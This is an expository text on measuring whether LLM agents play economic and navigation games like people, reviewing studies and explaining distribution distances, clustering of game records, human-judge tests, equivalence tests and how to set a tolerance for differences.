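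A judge who knew how the chatbot plays could identify it more often than Mei and colleagues' test does, by comparing how common each choice is among people and in the chatbot's record. In the running example, a gift of 0 must come from a person, a gift of 20 is three times as common among people, and a gift of 10 is less than half as common. With this judge, the invented agent wins 4% of pairs, ties 39% and loses 57%. Mei and colleagues consider such a test interesting but further from Turing's idea, because the judge must know beforehand how the machine plays.

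Their reply is a good one if the claim is that the agent could pass for one person. Saxena and colleagues used models to repeat a field experiment in which applicants for a call-centre job chose between two versions of it, such as office work at one wage and work from home at another. As the wage gap widened, the share of people choosing the better-paid version rose gradually, while LLMs tended to switch abruptly at some point. But the gradual curve could come from people who each switch abruptly at a different wage gap, so an LLM could resemble each applicant without matching the group's curve.

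The reply doesn't help a researcher who wants to use one model in place of a crowd. A thousand runs of a model that always gives 10 tokens would produce a thousand average contributions and no free-riders. Mei and colleagues acknowledge a related concern about deployment, since one chatbot deals with huge numbers of people and its narrow range of choices could reduce the diversity of behaviour.

The right measure therefore depends on the claim. Typicality is enough to support the claim that an agent's move would not look odd coming from a person. Showing that many runs of the agent can replace many people requires measuring the distance between their distributions of choices and deciding separately how large that distance may be.

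### The 11–20 money request game

In *Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates*, Gao, Burtch and colleagues (2024) tested this stronger claim with a simple and fairly obscure game. Each of two players asks for a whole number of shekels between 11 and 20 and receives that amount. A player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other gets an extra 20 shekels.

The safe choice is 20. Someone who expects the other player to ask for 20 should ask for 19, someone who expects 19 should ask for 18, and so on. Economists call the number of such steps a player's level, so 20 is level 0, 19 is level 1 and 17 is level 3. In the original experiment with 108 people, level 3 was typical.

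Gao and colleagues ran the game 1,000 times with each of eight LLMs in early 2024. The advanced models mostly asked for 19 or 20, two or three levels below the typical person. GPT-3.5 was the exception, with answers more varied than people's. They measured the Jensen–Shannon divergence between each model and the people, then used a permutation test to check whether chance could explain it. This test pools the human and model answers, shuffles the labels many times and counts how often the shuffled groups differ as much as the real ones. For every model, this happened in fewer than one in a thousand shuffles.

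That result alone is weak evidence of whether a model resembles a person, because one person asked 1,000 times would probably fail the same test. The models' reactions to changes in the game are better evidence. In one version, a player who asks for 20 also gets the bonus if the other player asks for 11. People chose 19 more often in this version, while GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus did not change their answers. In another version, which reduces the risk of asking for less than 20, people played much as before, but GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Sonnet changed their choices markedly. Translating the instructions into Chinese also changed how deeply GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 seemed to reason, though the rules were the same.

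Step-by-step prompts and other standard techniques mostly failed to make the answers more human. Showing the models examples of human answers helped a little. Centaur didn't match the people's distribution, despite its training on human choices. Only a version of GPT-4o trained on the human results did, and Gao and colleagues think it just copied the data from that one experiment.

Memorisation may explain some of the earlier successes with famous games. The models could recite the instructions for classic games that test the same kind of reasoning, but not for this one. These models are now old, so their exact answers are weak evidence about current ones. But a researcher who wants to use a newer model in place of people still has to show that its choices match theirs in games it could not have memorised.

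### A fixed depth of reasoning

Teo argues that one model's choices vary so little because an LLM plays at a single level of reasoning, which depends on its size and the type of game it recognises. On this account, the model does not work out a level from the particular game. A human distribution mixes people who reason at different levels, so one model cannot reproduce it.

His evidence comes partly from the beauty contest, a game in which players pick a number from 0 to 100 and whoever is closest to two-thirds of the average wins. A player who expects an average of 50 should pick about 33, and a player who expects others to pick 33 should pick 22. Perfectly rational players who all know each other to be rational would pick 0. In the original experiments, people's first guesses averaged about 37.

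Teo tested models from the Qwen 2.5 family in 360 combinations of size, prompt and other settings, across this game and the public goods game described earlier. He found that raising the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its next word, spread out the answers but did not reproduce the mixture of levels behind the human spread. In the invented study, a higher temperature might likewise scatter the agent's gifts around 10 tokens without producing a separate group that gives nothing.

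The claim is plausible for these models, but the evidence does not establish it for LLMs in general. The study is a working draft on one family of small and medium-sized open models, and its only human data for the beauty contest were published distributions of guesses. Gao and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 gave answers at every level in the 11–20 game, so at least one model did not keep to a single depth across runs.

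There is also evidence that models respond to the details of a game. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games. According to Teo, those models stopped cooperating in the last round when they knew it was the last, whereas his Qwen models did not. A distribution of opening moves cannot settle this disagreement, which is about whether a player's later moves respond to earlier play and to the number of rounds left.

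## Comparing whole games rather than single choices

Two players can make the same choices equally often in a repeated game and still play in opposite ways. Suppose a person and two agents each play five rounds of the public goods game from the invented study. In each game, the other three players alternate between giving everything and giving nothing.

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
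| Each of the other three | 20 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 20 | 12 |
| Person | 10 | 20 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 10 |
| Agent A | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Agent B | 10 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 20 | 10 |

From the second round on, the person copies what the others gave in the round before. Agent A ignores what the others gave. Agent B gives nothing after the others have been generous and everything after they have given nothing. All three average 10 tokens. The person and agent B both give 0 twice, 10 once and 20 twice, so every distance formula in the previous section would give a distance of zero between them.

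The researcher can tell the players apart by sorting each one's choices by situation. The person gave 20 more tokens after the others had given everything than after they had given nothing. Agent A gave the same amount in both situations, and agent B gave 20 fewer tokens after the others had given everything. Researchers can also sort choices by whether the player was ahead or behind, or by the player's own earlier moves.

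This only works if the other players vary. Four people who all copied one another would start at 10 tokens and stay there, as would four copies of agent A or four copies of agent B. An agent that plays only against copies of itself may never meet the situations that would show how it responds.

An agent's play in a repeated game can depend heavily on its opponent. In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues had GPT-4 play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against simple programs. GPT-4 never defected against a program that always cooperated. Against one that defected in the first round and cooperated in the other nine, GPT-4 cooperated in the first round and then defected in all the others. It earned 90 points, compared with the 72 it would have earned by continuing to cooperate.

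GPT-4 started cooperating again when the prompt said that other players sometimes make mistakes. The same information made people more forgiving in earlier experiments, although those games had no fixed end. Akata and colleagues also recruited 195 people, but all of them played against GPT-4, so the study has no data on how people treat a person or program that defects once.

### A race to develop AI

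A larger comparison uses a game about competition between AI developers. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of people played companies developing a new technology. In each round, both players choose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time. Safe moves a company forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. Choosing Unsafe also earns more points that round, with 2.4 against a Safe opponent and 2 against an Unsafe one. Choosing Safe earns 1 and 0.6 respectively.

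The race lasts at least five rounds. After the fifth and each later round, it ends with a probability of 20%, so the players never know which round is the last. Whoever is ahead at the end wins 100 points, and players who tie share them. But a winner, or a player who ties, may suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The probability of a setback is

maximum risk × (Unsafe rounds ÷ all rounds)

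The maximum risk is 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the game. With a maximum of 60%, a winner who chose Unsafe in six of nine rounds has a 40% chance of losing everything. The loser faces no such risk but gets no prize.

The players came from Prolific, an online recruitment platform, and 44% were South African. The researchers expected people to choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was higher, and expected attitudes to risk, measured beforehand, to predict their choices. The data supported neither hypothesis. People chose Unsafe about equally often at maximum risks of 60% and 90%.

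The researchers then looked for other explanations and found that the opponent's last move was the most reliable predictor. When a player had just chosen Safe and was level with the opponent, the odds of choosing Unsafe next were about 1.8 times as high (e^0.607) if the opponent had just played Unsafe rather than Safe. Such a player who chose Unsafe half the time after an opponent's Safe move would choose it about 65% of the time after an Unsafe one.

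The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about a quarter lower for each step they were ahead, a result that only just reached statistical significance. When the player had just chosen Unsafe and the opponent Safe, the estimates were slightly in the opposite direction. Fernández Domingos and Han describe these analyses as exploratory and warn that they don't establish causes.

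### Similar averages, different responses

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) compared 340 complete records from that experiment with games played by seven LLMs. Each LLM ran 30 races against a copy of itself, which gave 60 records, one for each player in each race. For each group of players, the researchers also trained a program to predict Unsafe choices from five facts: the player's last move, the opponent's last move, the gap between them, the maximum risk and the round number. The last two columns show which fact contributed most to the predictions.

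| Player | Unsafe choices, rounds 1–5 | Main predictor | Share of predictive weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% | Gap between players | 44% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | Opponent's last move | 51% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% | Opponent's last move | 43% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% | Gap between players | 33% |
| People | 56% | Opponent's last move | 48% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73% | Maximum risk | 35% |
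| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 73–83% | Opponent's last move | 34% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 83% | Maximum risk | 40% |

GPT-5.4-nano's average is the closest of the seven to the human average. But the opponent's last move, the main predictor of people's choices, carried only 7% of the weight in predicting GPT-5.4-nano's. These weights are rough evidence, because the programs predicted both groups' choices poorly. Their accuracy, averaged equally across Safe and Unsafe choices, was 54% for people and 53% for GPT-5.4-nano, compared with 50% for guessing. The regression on the human data is better evidence that people respond to their opponents.

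Claude Opus 5 seems to respond to its opponent about as much as people do, but only because it played against itself. It chose Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was lowest and almost never when it was high. Its copy did the same, so the opponent's last move only showed which version of the game they were playing. Claude Sonnet 5's profile looks closer to the human one, but it also played only against itself.

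A player's position in the race is also hard to interpret because players partly create it. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20% of the time when it was leading or tied for the lead and 33% when it was last, as expected if falling behind makes players choose Unsafe more often. When the prompt gave it a risk-seeking persona, the order reversed, to 63% when leading and 50% when last. Pham and colleagues suggest that choosing Unsafe is how a player gets ahead, so the reversal doesn't show that leading makes the agent bolder. A researcher could separate the two explanations by randomly assigning starting positions.

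### Why people appear in every pattern

To compare whole games, Pham and colleagues turned each record of play into 15 numbers: the player's move, the opponent's move and the gap before the move in each of the first five rounds. A clustering program then grouped similar records without predefined groups. It found eleven patterns and left out 98 of the 760 records as unusual. In the largest pattern, both players open with Safe. In the next largest, both choose Unsafe in the second round.

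All eleven patterns occur among people, but all of Claude Opus 5's records fall into two patterns, as do 93% of Claude Sonnet 5's, and 95% of GPT-5-nano's fall into three. GPT-5.4-nano differs from both the people and the other models because 52% of its records fit no pattern.

Some of this contrast comes from the design, which has 340 human records but only 60 from each model, so a rare pattern is more likely to turn up among the people. If 3% of a group's records follow some pattern, 60 independent records would miss it about 16% of the time, while 340 would almost never miss it. The two records from one race are also closely related, so 60 overstates the number of independent records (how to count such data is discussed later). But sample size can explain only a few missing patterns. If Claude Opus 5 varied as people do, its records would be unlikely to all follow just two patterns.

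Opponents probably matter more, because each record includes the opponent's moves. The people played many different opponents, while each model played only against itself. A cautious model paired with its copy can't produce a record in which a cautious player faces an aggressive one. The models might show more patterns if they played against one another or against the recorded moves of people.

The number of patterns also depends on the method. When the researchers sorted the people into four types, 39% were cautious starters, 50% were aggressive starters who tended to reciprocate, and about 6% fell into each of the other two types. GPT-5-nano was a cautious starter 99% of the time. GPT-5.4-nano was the only one of the seven models to appear in all four types. The types overlapped a good deal, so neither grouping is definitive.

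Persona prompts could make agents' behaviour more varied, but not necessarily for the same reasons that people's behaviour varies, even if a researcher gave the agents the same mix of attitudes to risk as the people. People's measured attitudes had almost no relation to how often they chose Unsafe (a correlation of −0.015), while switching models from the most cautious persona to the boldest raised their Unsafe rates by 50 to 98 percentage points.

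Pham and colleagues also trained a classifier to identify which of the eight groups had produced a given record. It was correct for 38.9% of records, compared with 12.5% expected by chance. It correctly identified 96.7% of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's records but only 33.2% of people's, the lowest rate for any group.

This doesn't mean that the models pass for people. Suppose people spread evenly over ten patterns, while each of three models splits its games equally between two of these patterns, and no two models share a pattern. A classifier that gives every group equal weight assigns each pattern to the group that plays it most often. It therefore assigns six patterns to the models and four to people, and recognises only 40% of human records. With just one of those models in the comparison, it would recognise 80%. The low figure comes from how varied people are and how many models they are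 compared with.

### Checking that a player can follow the game

An Unsafe choice is weak evidence of a player's strategy if the player has lost track of the race. Pham and colleagues therefore ran a comprehension audit, collecting 685 answers from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct about the rules, the state of the game and the consequences of moves. The model recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time and always read the single-round payoff table correctly. But it was right only 37% of the time when it had to work out the current state from the history, 22% when it had to update the state after a move, and 17% when it had to calculate an expected payoff. A quiz on the rules alone would not have revealed these failures.

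The audit's main limit is that it tested only one small, older model, which was not among the seven compared with people, so it can't show whether Claude Opus 5 or GPT-5.4-nano followed the race. A complete comparison would audit every model and ask people the same questions, since some of them may also misjudge the probability of a setback.

The effect of a small prompt change can also grow over a game. The researchers ran 30 races with the usual prompt and 30 with a card showing the immediate consequences of each move. Only 3.3% of first-round choices changed, so a check of opening moves alone would have found almost no effect. The overall Unsafe rate, however, rose from 52.0% to 60.8%, though the uncertainty ranges for those rates overlap, so the size of the rise is unclear.

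A player can also understand the opponent but fail to act on that understanding. In the Battle of the Sexes, two players each choose between two options and score nothing unless they choose the same one. One option gives the first player 10 points and the second 7, and the other gives them 7 and 10. People often take turns. When Akata and colleagues paired GPT-4 with a program that alternated, GPT-4 kept choosing the option that could give it 10 points, so it matched the program only half the time and scored 50 points over ten rounds. Alternating in step with the program would have given it 85.

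When asked what the program would do next, GPT-4 predicted the alternation correctly from the fifth round on, but it hadn't used this when choosing its own moves. When prompted to predict the other player's move before making its own, it began to alternate too. A comprehension audit could therefore have given GPT-4 a good result for following the game, even though it didn't play like people who take turns. Researchers can use the same test on newer models.

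### Programs that predict the next move

In the rock-paper-scissors study, people and LLMs faced the same computer opponents, so the choice of opponent could not explain differences in how they played. Wang and colleagues tested their predictive programs on games not used to fit them. They chose the simplest of the programs that predicted almost as well as the best one.

The chosen programs differ in how much they record about the opponent. The program for people counts how often the opponent plays each of the three moves. The program for Gemini 2.5 Pro keeps nine counts, which record what follows each move, and the program for GPT-5.1 keeps a table of 27. If an opponent kept repeating rock, paper, scissors in that order, the three counts would be equal and wouldn't help predict the next move, but the nine counts would soon show that paper always follows rock.

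People do pick up on sequences, though. Their program also learns which replies have worked after each combination of the two players' last moves, so it could beat the cycling opponent by trial and error. This may be why people improved more slowly than the strongest LLMs but ended up winning at a similar rate against the opponents that didn't adapt. An average over all 300 rounds would reduce the slower improvement and the similar final win rate to a single gap.

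The program for the open model GPT OSS 120B also keeps only three counts, yet the model's win rate fell as the game went on. The researchers suspect it could not make good use of a long history. No group could exploit the most complex of the non-adaptive opponents. None of the chosen programs accounts for the possibility that the opponent may be modelling the player.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their program describes average human play. Some people, especially experts, may track sequences as closely as Gemini 2.5 Pro does. Fitting a program to each person's game would better show how many do, although 300 moves may be too few to identify an individual's method reliably.

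### Asking judges who looks human

In video games, play often follows a path through a space, and researchers can ask people whether that path looks human. Milani, Juliani and colleagues (2023), in *Navigates Like Me*, showed judges pairs of short videos of a character running to a target. A person controlled the character in one video, and an AI agent controlled it in the other. Judges had to pick the video in which the character moved more like a person would in the real world.

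Two earlier agents had swung the camera wildly and run into walls. The researchers trained a new one with penalties for sudden turns, collisions and slow movement, and let it turn at finer angles. All three agents reached the target in about 12 seconds, so judges were unlikely to identify any of them by skill. Each judge saw six pairs. The median judge correctly picked the human in 83% of pairs for each of the earlier agents and in 50% for the new one.

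The researchers count an agent as passing if the 95% confidence interval (a range of values compatible with the data) for the median judge's accuracy includes 50%. The new agent passed, but a rule like this is easier to pass with less data. If judges are right 60% of the time, 20 independent judgements give an interval from about 39% to 81%, and the agent passes. With 2,000 judgements, the interval runs from about 58% to 62%, and the same agent fails.

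When the researchers repeatedly drew 50 of the new agent's 92 judges, the agent always passed, but the average interval ran from 44% to 63%. Samples of 50 would therefore not have ruled out a median judge who could usually spot the human.

The median can also be at chance level even when many judges can tell the difference. If 60 of 100 judges get three of the six pairs right and the other 40 get all six right, the median is 50%, but the judges are right 70% of the time overall. This doesn't seem to have happened here, because the middle half of the judges scored between 33% and 67%, about what guessing would produce.

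The result is therefore reasonable evidence that these judges couldn't spot the agent in these videos. But all the judges for an agent saw the same six pairs, so adding judges would reveal little about its other runs. The judges also watched for only seconds and compared what they saw with their own idea of human movement. An agent that took the same smooth route in every run might fool each judge, even if real players took many different routes.

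### Comparing the paths themselves

A researcher can instead compare the recorded paths. Colbert and Saeedi (2022), in *Human-Like Navigation Behavior*, cut each path into short segments of 4 to 32 steps and shifted every segment to the same starting point. They measured the distance between two players' collections of segments, then compared it with the distances they got after mixing the two collections. At one of their settings, the resulting score is about 90% if both collections come from the same source and falls towards zero as they diverge.

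Two people and two agents each completed the same 40 mazes. Comparing the two people with each other provided a human reference for the agents' scores. With four-step segments, the two people scored 70% against each other. An agent trained by trial and error scored 74% against the people's combined data, and one that followed a programmed route to the nearest token scored 0%. With longer segments, the trained agent and the human pair had similar scores.

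Combining the people makes it easy for an agent to be closer to them than they are to each other. If one person typically turns by 10 degrees and the other by 30, they are 20 degrees apart, but an agent that turns by 20 degrees is only 10 from each of them. A fairer test would compare the agent with each person separately, using the same number of mazes. It would also need more than two people, because one pair can't show how much people normally differ from each other.

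Colbert and Saeedi also scored the two earlier agents that Milani and colleagues' judges could tell from people, using paths from the study that introduced those agents. The agents scored about 20% and 9% against people, so the path test is consistent with the judges' verdicts here. The human reference was about 90%, but it came from splitting one anonymous pool of human games at random. The same person's games could fall into both halves, so this figure mostly reflects sampling noise rather than differences between people. An agent could therefore score well below 90% and still be as close to a typical player as another person is.

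The segments also leave out what was happening around the player. The mazes contained enemies, but when the researcher keeps only the movement, a swerve away from an enemy looks the same as a swerve for no reason. An agent that swerved as often as people do, but at the wrong moments, could score as well on this test as agent B does when the researcher counts only the tokens it gave.

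## Setting a tolerance for the difference

In the invented study, people give 10 tokens on average and the agent gives 11. A researcher can run an ordinary significance test to see whether sampling error could easily produce a gap of that size. The test divides the gap by its standard error, which combines the uncertainty about the people with the much smaller uncertainty about the agent:

1 ÷ √(1.58² + 0.13²) = 1 ÷ 1.59 ≈ 0.63

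By convention, the gap is significant if the result is beyond about ±1.96. This result is well within that range, so a paper would report no significant difference, and many readers would conclude that the agent gives as much as people do.

That conclusion doesn't follow. An agent that gave 13 tokens would also not differ significantly from the people, because 3 ÷ 1.59 ≈ 1.89. With only six people, the standard error would be about 3.2 tokens, and even an agent that gave 16 of its 20 tokens would not differ significantly from them. Testing fewer people makes it easier to find no significant difference, because the researcher starts by assuming that there is no difference and rejects that assumption only if the data are strong enough. The rule that Milani and colleagues applied to their navigation agent has the same weakness.

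### The equivalence test

An equivalence test starts by assuming that the agent and the people differ by at least some amount that matters, called the tolerance. The researcher declares them similar only if the data rule out a difference that large.

Suppose the tolerance is 2 tokens. The agent could be too mean or too generous, so the researcher runs two one-sided tests, a procedure often abbreviated to TOST. The first checks whether the data rule out an agent that gives at least 2 tokens less than people, and the second whether they rule out one that gives at least 2 tokens more:

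(2 + 1) ÷ 1.59 ≈ 1.89

(2 − 1) ÷ 1.59 ≈ 0.63

Each result has to exceed 1.645, which would happen by chance 5% of the time if the true difference were exactly at the limit being tested. Only the first result does, so the agent is probably not 2 tokens less generous than people, but it could well be 2 tokens more generous.

A confidence interval gives the same answer in one step. The first test succeeds if the gap minus 1.645 standard errors is above −2, and the second succeeds if the gap plus 1.645 standard errors is below 2. Those two values are the ends of the 90% interval:

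1 ± 1.645 × 1.59, or about −1.6 to 3.6 tokens

The agent passes only if the whole interval lies between −2 and 2. Researchers use 90% rather than the more familiar 95% because each test allows a 5% risk at its own end. The two risks don't add up, since the true difference can't be 2 tokens too low and 2 tokens too high at once. (A correction for small samples widens the interval slightly, to about −1.7 to 3.7.)

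Here the interval contains zero but also extends well past 2, so the data show neither a difference nor similarity. The table compares this result with three others, on the assumption that the agent's choices vary equally in every row.

| People tested | Agent's mean | 90% interval for the difference | Significance test | Equivalence test, tolerance 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 11 | −1.6 to 3.6 | No difference found | Similarity not shown |
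| 2,400 | 10 | −0.3 to 0.3 | No difference found | Similar |
| 2,400 | 11 | 0.7 to 1.3 | Different | Similar |
| 2,400 | 14 | 3.7 to 4.3 | Different | Too different |

In the third row, the agent almost certainly gives more than people do, but by less than 2 tokens, so it counts as both different and similar. With 24 people, the interval extends 2.6 tokens either side of the measured gap, so a tolerance of 2 is below the precision floor, the smallest tolerance any agent could pass with that sample.

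### Four sources of a tolerance

So far the tolerance of 2 tokens has been arbitrary. Researchers usually base a tolerance on the decision they have to make, how much people differ from one another, a convention or the data themselves. In the invented study, these sources would give quite different figures.

| Source | Tolerance | Does −1.6 to 3.6 fit inside it? |
|---|---|---|
| The decision at stake | 2 tokens | No |
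| Human-to-human variation, from two halves of the sample | About 3.2 tokens | No |
| A convention of 0.2 standard deviations | 1.55 tokens | No |
| A bound read off the data | 3.6 tokens | Yes, by construction |

The first figure could arise when a researcher wants to use the agent to forecast the cost of paying a group of four players. Each contributed token adds one token to the group's total earnings, so an error of 2 tokens per player puts the forecast off by 8, out of about 120. If the budget can cover an error of 8 tokens but no more, the tolerance is 2 tokens per player.

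*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), by Calderon and co-authors, presents a test to help researchers decide whether an LLM can replace the people who label their data, for example by marking comments as abusive. The test's tolerance, ε, lowers the score the LLM has to beat. If a person scores 0.70 and ε is 0.1, the LLM must score above 0.60. Researchers are supposed to justify ε by the cost and effort of human labelling, the labellers' expertise, the harm a wrong label would do and how central the labels are to the study.

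This is the best source when there is a definite decision, because the number then has a practical meaning. But it makes the verdict specific to one user. A tolerance that suits someone drawing up a budget may be far too loose for someone studying generosity, and a researcher who is curious whether agents resemble people has no decision to start from. Costs can also loosen the tolerance for reasons unrelated to likeness. An LLM is much cheaper than a person, so a large saving can justify accepting noticeably worse labels even though the LLM is no more like a person.

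A tolerance set by convention needs no such argument. *Orchestrating LLM Agents for Scientific Research* (An, 2026) compared about 1,000 official SAT mathematics questions with questions written by two LLMs. AI judges scored every question on 24 criteria, and the tolerance for each was 0.2 standard deviations. An's reasons were that researchers conventionally regard smaller differences as trivial, that 0.1 would need impractically large samples, and that 0.3 would be too lenient.

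The second reason concerns a researcher's resources, which have no bearing on how large a difference matters. A tolerance in standard deviations also depends on how varied the comparison group is. A tolerance of 0.2 standard deviations is 1.55 tokens when people's gifts have a standard deviation of 7.75 tokens, but it would be 0.3 tokens if nearly everyone gave between 8 and 12 and the standard deviation were 1.5. In An's study, one judge gave the official questions an average of 4.90 out of 5 for grammar and both sets of AI-written questions 4.98. Few teachers would care about a difference of 0.08 points, but grammar failed the equivalence test, probably because nearly every question scored close to 5 and the standard deviation was therefore small.

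The last source of a tolerance is the result itself. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, studied what happens when a new version of a model takes over scoring research proposals. They gave the old and new versions the same facts about each proposal to see whether this would bring their scores together. Doing so narrowed the gap by 0.060 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from −0.039 to 0.158. They report that the data exclude effects of 0.143 or larger, where 0.143 is the upper end of the corresponding 90% interval.

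Reporting a bound is more informative than saying that an effect was not significant, but a bound only shows what the data exclude. Zhang and Yang conclude that supplying the same facts is not a fix. On their set of reference proposals, the versions differed by about 0.3 standard deviations, so the data don't rule out that the facts closed nearly half the gap. The bound can't settle whether that improvement would be useful. If a researcher used the bound as the tolerance, every agent would pass. With six people in the invented study, the bound would be about 6.2 tokens, so the agent would count as "similar" within 6.2 tokens.

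### How much people differ from one another

Variation between people is an attractive basis for the tolerance because it seems unfair to require an agent to be closer to people than they are to each other. He, Leng and colleagues (2025) argue in *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* that such a tolerance reflects what researchers already accept when they compare people with people, rather than an arbitrary cut-off.

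But there are many human differences to choose from. Two people picked at random from the invented study differ by 8.4 tokens on average, which would let almost any agent pass. A claim about average contributions requires a comparison between groups, and the easiest way to get two groups is to split the sample at random. The typical difference between the means of two halves of 12 people is

√(7.75²/12 + 7.75²/12) ≈ 3.2 tokens

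With 400 people, each half has 200, and the same formula gives about 0.8 tokens. Both halves come from the same population, so the difference between them is only sampling noise, which shrinks as the sample grows even though the people are no more alike. A researcher who uses this difference as the tolerance gets a looser tolerance by testing fewer people.

Suppose an agent gives 12.5 tokens, 2.5 more than the people gave. That difference is within the tolerance if the researcher tested 24 people, but far outside it if the researcher tested 400. Huang and colleagues' figure of 2.0 for sampling noise would also grow if they had fewer people, so it is a sensible floor for the distances they measured but a poor tolerance.

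A proper equivalence test doesn't remove the problem. We can see this by considering an agent whose true mean is one token above the population's and comparing its chances of passing under the two kinds of tolerance.

| People tested | Chance of passing, split-half tolerance | Chance of passing, tolerance fixed at 2 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | About 22% | Almost none |
| 400 | About 1% | About 79% |

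The agent is within 2 tokens of people. More data make this easier to confirm with the fixed tolerance, but make the same agent fail with the split-half tolerance.

A single split is also unreliable, since two halves of 12 people could easily differ by less than one token or by more than five. He and colleagues calculated their tolerance from two groups of people who had judged the truth of political statements. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the tolerance averaged 0.034 over ten runs with a standard deviation of 0.030, so it was probably close to zero in some runs.

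A better yardstick is a difference that would remain however many people took part. The researcher could run the game with 200 people in March and another 200 in September. If the averages are 9.2 and 10.8, they differ by 1.6 tokens, twice what sampling noise would typically produce. Removing the noise leaves

√(1.6² − 0.8²) ≈ 1.4 tokens

as a rough estimate of how much average play changes between sessions. Two sessions are too few for a firm figure, but adding people to each would make the estimate more precise without driving it towards zero.

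Published studies of the same effect provide a broader version of this yardstick, and their results can differ greatly. Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation*, rebuilt 12 well-known experiments and ran them on ten LLMs. In 54% of the comparisons where an LLM reproduced the direction of the human effect, the effect was less than half or more than twice the published size.

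An agent can miss the size of an original effect by a wide margin and still be no further from it than a later group of people was, so a wide miss is not necessarily a failure. Forsythe and colleagues originally found that ultimatum offers exceeded dictator offers by 1.58 standard deviations, but two of the later sources that Liu and colleagues list put the difference at about 0.4. For three of the effects, they list nine later human estimates, and five of these are less than half the original. Some of the later studies used different designs or measures of effect size, so not all of this spread comes from differences between people.

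But a tolerance wide enough to cover all these studies would be of little use. The regular players described earlier gave 5 tokens on average and the first-time players gave 10, so with a tolerance of 6 tokens the researcher would have to call the two groups similar. The tolerance should be smaller than any difference the researcher needs to detect to support the claim.

### Retesting the same people

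For a claim about individuals, the natural yardstick is how much the same person's behaviour varies from one day to another. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) collected data on this from 1,052 American adults. An AI interviewer talked with each of them for about two hours. They then answered survey questions and played five economic games for real money, and repeated the survey and games two weeks later.

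Park and colleagues also had an LLM (Claude Opus 5.5 in the revised version of the study) imitate each person. Some simulations received only the person's demographic traits, while those given the most information received the interview and the person's answers to other survey questions. The table compares the simulations with the people's own consistency and with some simple guesses. Survey scores are the share of answers that match the person's first answers, and game scores are the average error on a scale from 0 to 1.

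| Predictor of a person's first answers | Survey answers matched | Average error in games |
|---|---|---|
| The same person, two weeks later | 79.5% | 0.21 |
| Simulation from interview and survey | 72.8% | 0.29 |
| Simulation from demographic traits | 60.4% | 0.27 |
| Same guess for everyone (most common answer or average choice) | 59.3% | 0.28 |
| Random guessing | 35% | 0.39 |

The 72.8% would be hard to judge without the first row. People changed 20.5% of their survey answers within two weeks, so nobody should expect a simulation to match 100%. If the tolerance is how much people's own answers change, the richest simulation fails on the survey, because it missed 27.2% of answers. It also fails on the games. Park and colleagues use the retest as a benchmark and don't set a pass mark.

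The bottom rows matter as much as the top one. The richest simulation reached 92% of people's own consistency on the survey (72.8 ÷ 79.5), which sounds excellent. But giving everyone the most common answer reaches 75%. Of the distance between that guess and the retest, the simulation covered

(72.8 − 59.3) ÷ (79.5 − 59.3) ≈ 67%

In the games, it did no better than assuming everyone makes the average choice. The two-hour interviews helped predict what people said about politics and religion, but not what they did with money.

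Poor data can loosen this yardstick as well. Suppose one participant in ten had clicked through the second survey at random. Their answers would match 35% of the time, so measured consistency would fall to

0.9 × 79.5% + 0.1 × 35% ≈ 75%

The simulation would still score 72.8%, because the comparison uses people's first answers, but its shortfall would shrink from 6.7 percentage points to about 2.3. Memory has the opposite effect, because people who remember what they said two weeks ago look more consistent than they are, which makes the human baseline too strict.

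A simulation can also agree with a person more often than he agrees with himself on a retest. Someone who would answer yes on 80% of days and no on the other 20% gives the same answer on two separate days only 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). A simulation that always answers yes would agree with him 80% of the time, even though its answers don't vary as his do.

The invented study has only one round per person, so it can't show how much each person's choices would vary on a retest. They might not vary at all, in which case any error in predicting an individual would be too large, or they might vary by 8.4 tokens, the average difference between two strangers.

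### Replacing one person with a machine

Another way to use human variation is to put the machine into a group of people and see whether the group changes. He and colleagues did this with people who had labelled the same items. They measured how well a group agreed using Krippendorff's alpha:

1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The researchers replaced one person at a time with GPT-4o mini and compared the average alpha of these mixed groups with the alpha for the people alone. The tolerance was the difference in alpha between two separate groups of people, multiplied by a fraction they chose.

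| | Film ratings | Truth of political statements |
|---|---|---|
| People in the group | 19 | 43 |
| Average tolerance | 0.025 | 0.034 |
| Alpha, people only | 0.199 | 0.098 |
| Alpha, one person replaced by the LLM | 0.199 | 0.100 |
| Alpha, one person replaced by random labels | 0.164 | 0.090 |
| Verdict on the LLM | Similar | Similarity not shown |

On the political statements, the LLM changed alpha by only 0.002 and still failed the test, largely because the tolerance varied so much between runs. Random labels, which contain no information, reduced alpha by 0.008 and also failed. More worryingly, they would have passed as an acceptable substitute for a person if the tolerance had stayed at its average of 0.034.

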